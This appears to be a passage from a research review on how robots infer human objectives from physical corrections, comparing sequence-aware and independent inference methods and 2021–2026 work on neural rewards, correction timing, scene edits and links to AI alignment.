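It isn't clear what the arms did while the researchers were recording. If they replanned after every correction, as in the full method, then the estimates of whichever method was running influenced the corrections used to judge all three. If they only kept to each bent trajectory, the recordings don't show how people would respond to a robot that changes its plan between pushes. The experiments would then also not have tested one of Sequence's weaknesses, which is that its likelihood ignores replanning.

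The paper's abstract says that users convey their objective best when the robot considers the whole sequence. The results support this in that Sequence recovered more from the same pushes, but they don't show that people would have to push less. A robot could save people work by identifying the objective early and finishing the task alone, but it saves no work on that task if it becomes confident only after the last push. In the 2018 study of the one-feature rule, better inference did not measurably reduce people's effort.

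## Research on human corrections from mid-2021 to 2026

In July 2021, soon after Li and colleagues presented their paper, Losey and colleagues posted a preprint of *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the journal article that brings together the 2017 and 2018 methods. They still assume in their derivation that corrections are conditionally independent, but note in a footnote that the work by Li and colleagues "extends our approach to cases where the interactions are not conditionally independent". Losey, who worked on both papers, seems to have regarded Sequence as an addition to the simpler rule for tasks where corrections interact, not a replacement for it.

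Most later researchers have also treated corrections as independent. They have mainly tried to get more information from each correction, for example from when the person stepped in, and have paid little attention to how one correction relates to the next.

### Learning a reward without hand-chosen features

The methods described so far all need a designer to list the features in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) removed that requirement. A neural network takes the state of the robot and nearby objects and outputs a reward between −1 and 1. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states. The person can guide the arm through a whole task, push it to fix part of its motion, or rank motions they have watched, and all three kinds of feedback train the same network.

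A correction covers only a snippet of the trajectory, ξ_c. The method turns it into two kinds of comparison. The corrected snippet should earn more reward than the snippet of the robot's motion that it replaced. It should also earn more than random, smooth distortions of itself, on the reasoning that the person could have made one of those corrections and didn't. For each alternative ξ_alt, the probability that the correction is better is

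P(ξ_c better than ξ_alt) = exp(R(ξ_c)) / ( exp(R(ξ_c)) + exp(R(ξ_alt)) )

Training adjusts the network to maximise these probabilities. The alternatives replace the normaliser used in the earlier methods, and the robot only has to sample a few nearby alternatives.

The training objective adds up a separate term for each correction. Unlike the 2017 rule, the method keeps old corrections and retrains on all of them after each new one, but it does not account for whether one push made another necessary. It can therefore make the same mistake as Independent. In the worked example with two arms, comparing each push only with the position it replaced gives a probability of 0.26 that the person cares about the bag's shape, while Independent gives 0.27.

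The random distortions could make this worse. For the first push in the grocery bag task, they might include trajectories on which both arms move left together. The robot would learn that the person had rejected these trajectories, when in fact the person couldn't have produced them. Mehta and Losey acknowledge the related problem that someone who can't reach across a table will always stop short when guiding the arm, and the robot may mistake the stopping point for the goal. They suggest that rankings could reveal the error, because the person can still recognise a motion that goes all the way across.

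Fifteen people tested the method on a Franka Emika arm. Each taught the arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. They repeated the task with three other learning methods, none of which used hand-chosen features. The unified method had lower regret than two of the other methods on the table and pouring tasks, and lower regret than all three on the task of keeping away from the person. Participants also rated it the best learner.

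The study provides little evidence about corrections in particular. Each participant gave the unified method two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. With two of the other methods, participants could have made corrections but gave six full demonstrations instead, because after the first two the robot's behavior was still too far off to be worth correcting.

In a separate experiment that relied more on corrections, Mehta and Losey compared their network with two methods that use features. Ten simulated people gave a real UR10 arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had every relevant feature, the network did no better than the other methods, and it did worse on a task about keeping a cup upright. With one feature missing, it beat both methods on two of three tasks, and with no features it beat them on all three. So the network mainly helps when features are missing,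 the problem Bobu and colleagues had studied.

Mehta and Losey cite the 2021 paper once, in a list of six works on learning from physical corrections. They don't discuss its argument about independence, and they didn't test Sequence.

### What the moment of intervention reveals

People also convey information by choosing when to push. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this with data from an earlier experiment by their laboratory at Yale, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). In that experiment, 120 people each watched a Kinova arm make 64 attempts to put shapes into holes of the matching colour. They could push the arm whenever they liked and believed it was learning from them, but it followed paths the researchers had planned, some of which led slightly off target or to the wrong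 hole. The experiment produced 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a person would first intervene, given the robot's planned path and an assumed goal. A robot can then use the timing of an intervention to infer the goal. For example, if people would have let the arm continue when hole A was the goal, an early push is evidence against hole A. A second model did not use timing. It predicted where the person would let go of the gripper from where they first grabbed it and the direction they started to move it. The combined model multiplied the two probabilities, with more weight on timing.

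For corrections that began in the first 90% of the path, the combined model estimated the goal better than either model alone. When the researchers included later corrections, it did worse than the spatial model. Timing also stopped helping once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the hole. Timing can therefore help a robot guess the goal early in a correction, but it didn't improve the estimate of exactly where a shape has to be to fall in.

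A later paper from the same laboratory used only the 876 corrections made in the first 90% of the path. People apparently made about three-quarters of their corrections in the last 10%, where timing didn't help.

The study also gives evidence about how people decide to intervene. Wang and colleagues gave one version of their network seven measures of the robot's motion, including whether it was moving in the direction a person would expect. Another version, which stood in for the usual noisily rational model, had only a measure of the path's efficiency. The version with seven measures predicted interventions better. This suggests that reward alone doesn't explain when people intervene, though it is a fairly narrow test of noisy rationality, since people may care about more than efficiency.

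### Two ways of using time

The 2021 method already uses timing, because its search for D* covers both when and how the person could have pushed. Candidate weights become less likely if someone with those weights would have done much better by pushing at a different moment.

Li and colleagues derive the expected timing of corrections from the reward, assuming an ideal person who knows the robot's plan and chooses the best moments, whereas Wang and colleagues learn it from what people did. Those people often waited until the arm had nearly arrived. Someone who is slow to notice a mistake will correct it later than an ideal person with the same reward weights would, so Sequence could wrongly treat the delay as evidence about what they want. Limiting the search to times when people are likely to intervene might help, but none of these papers includes a test of this.

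The Yale data might also show how often corrections depend on one another. Participants could correct the arm several times in one attempt, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the first correction "to keep the problem tractable". Their results therefore exclude any push made to fix a problem caused by an earlier one.

### Preferences from before and after a push

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to train a network that scores each moment of the robot's motion. Like Mehta and Losey, they trained on comparisons, but some of their comparisons came from before the person touched the robot.

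Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that the corrected path after an intervention is better than the rest of the robot's planned path, and compared the two either as wholes or at 30 matching points. They tried assuming either that the robot's motion gets steadily worse before the intervention or that it improves to a peak and then gets worse.

They tested the scores on inferring the person's goal and on predicting how long it would be before the person intervened. The table gives results from when they were choosing between versions of the method. The goal error is a KL divergence, which measures how far the robot's probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal, and zero means an exact match.

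| Comparisons used for training | Goal error | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned paths, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Corrected and planned paths, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Motion gets steadily worse beforehand | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Motion peaks, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

Behaviour after the push was most informative about the goal, and behaviour before it about when the person would intervene. A model that combined the point-by-point comparisons with the steady decline did well on both tests, but not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about equally well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

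These networks also did much better than linear scores, which had a goal error of at least 1.57. The 2017 and 2021 methods also use linear rewards, but with different features for different tasks, so this result does not test them directly.

The goal errors may make the approach look better than it is, because Wang and Fitzgerald trained the network to match its inferred goals to the true ones, so it learned from labelled goals as well as from comparisons. They also haven't used the scores to control a robot, so it isn't known whether people would need to correct the robot less. The method infers a goal from each correction separately.

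### Correcting the scene

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address the problem of side effects by having the person correct the robot's environment instead of its motion. Their method, FERRET, keeps replaying the motion in a virtual scene while the person edits the scene, until they find the motion acceptable. For example, a person who wants the arm to keep away from a laptop can move the laptop. Since the motion hasn't changed, the moved object must be what made it acceptable.

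FERRET learns new features from these edits and from movements of the robot. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could learn this from movements of the robot. A model that used the robot's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature from edits that moved the laptop away. Two models that also represented relations between objects tended to mark too wide an area as off limits. They did better than the first model at learning to avoid the laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup.

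An edit can still be ambiguous, because moving the laptop also changes its distance from the cup. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and plan a user study, so they haven't yet shown that people would find editing a scene natural. Moving objects would also help little with the grocery bag, whose shape depends on the two arms holding it.

Li and colleagues try to explain a side effect by looking at the pushes around it, whereas Ngui and colleagues try to get feedback with fewer side effects. Ngui and colleagues' approach lets the robot keep treating corrections separately, as all three of these 2026 papers do. None of the three cites the 2021 paper, and work that drops the independence assumption appears to be rare. This may be partly because separate comparisons are easy to add up when training a neural network, while Sequence needs a list of candidate weights and a difficult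 search for each one.

### Corrections and large general models

Some robots in 2026 run directly on general-purpose AI models, but the main tests of these models give them little chance to learn from physical corrections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed 40 specialised robot-control models on a simulated benchmark, although it completed only 22% of attempts and was poor at coordinating two arms. Its weights stayed fixed and it kept no memory between attempts, so a correction could not have had a lasting effect. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine general models on real robot arms, and the strongest earned 45% to 48% of the available points. The models received instructions, camera images and readings from the arms, but no human corrections.

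People still correct robots run by trained neural networks, though often without touching them. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), an operator adjusts the robot's hands through virtual-reality controllers while it works, and the researchers add the recordings to the next version's training data. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses human corrections to limit the directions in which a robot may adjust its movements, then lets the robot find the right adjustment by trial and error. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people correct a robot with phrases such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". These systems use corrections to change how the robot acts, not to estimate how much the person cares about each feature.

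### Ties to AI alignment research

Learning an objective from physical corrections is a small version of the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Losey and colleagues make this connection in the journal article, where they describe the most general form of their problem as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan, proposed this model of alignment in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.

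This research also has institutional ties to AI safety. CHAI, which works on alignment, publicised the 2017 paper in *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017), a notice that describes Dragan as one of the center's co-principal investigators. It also publicised the one-feature paper in March 2018. Li and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, as well as from the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. They make no claim about AI risk in the 2021 paper, and the funding is not evidence of what Losey or the other researchers think about it.
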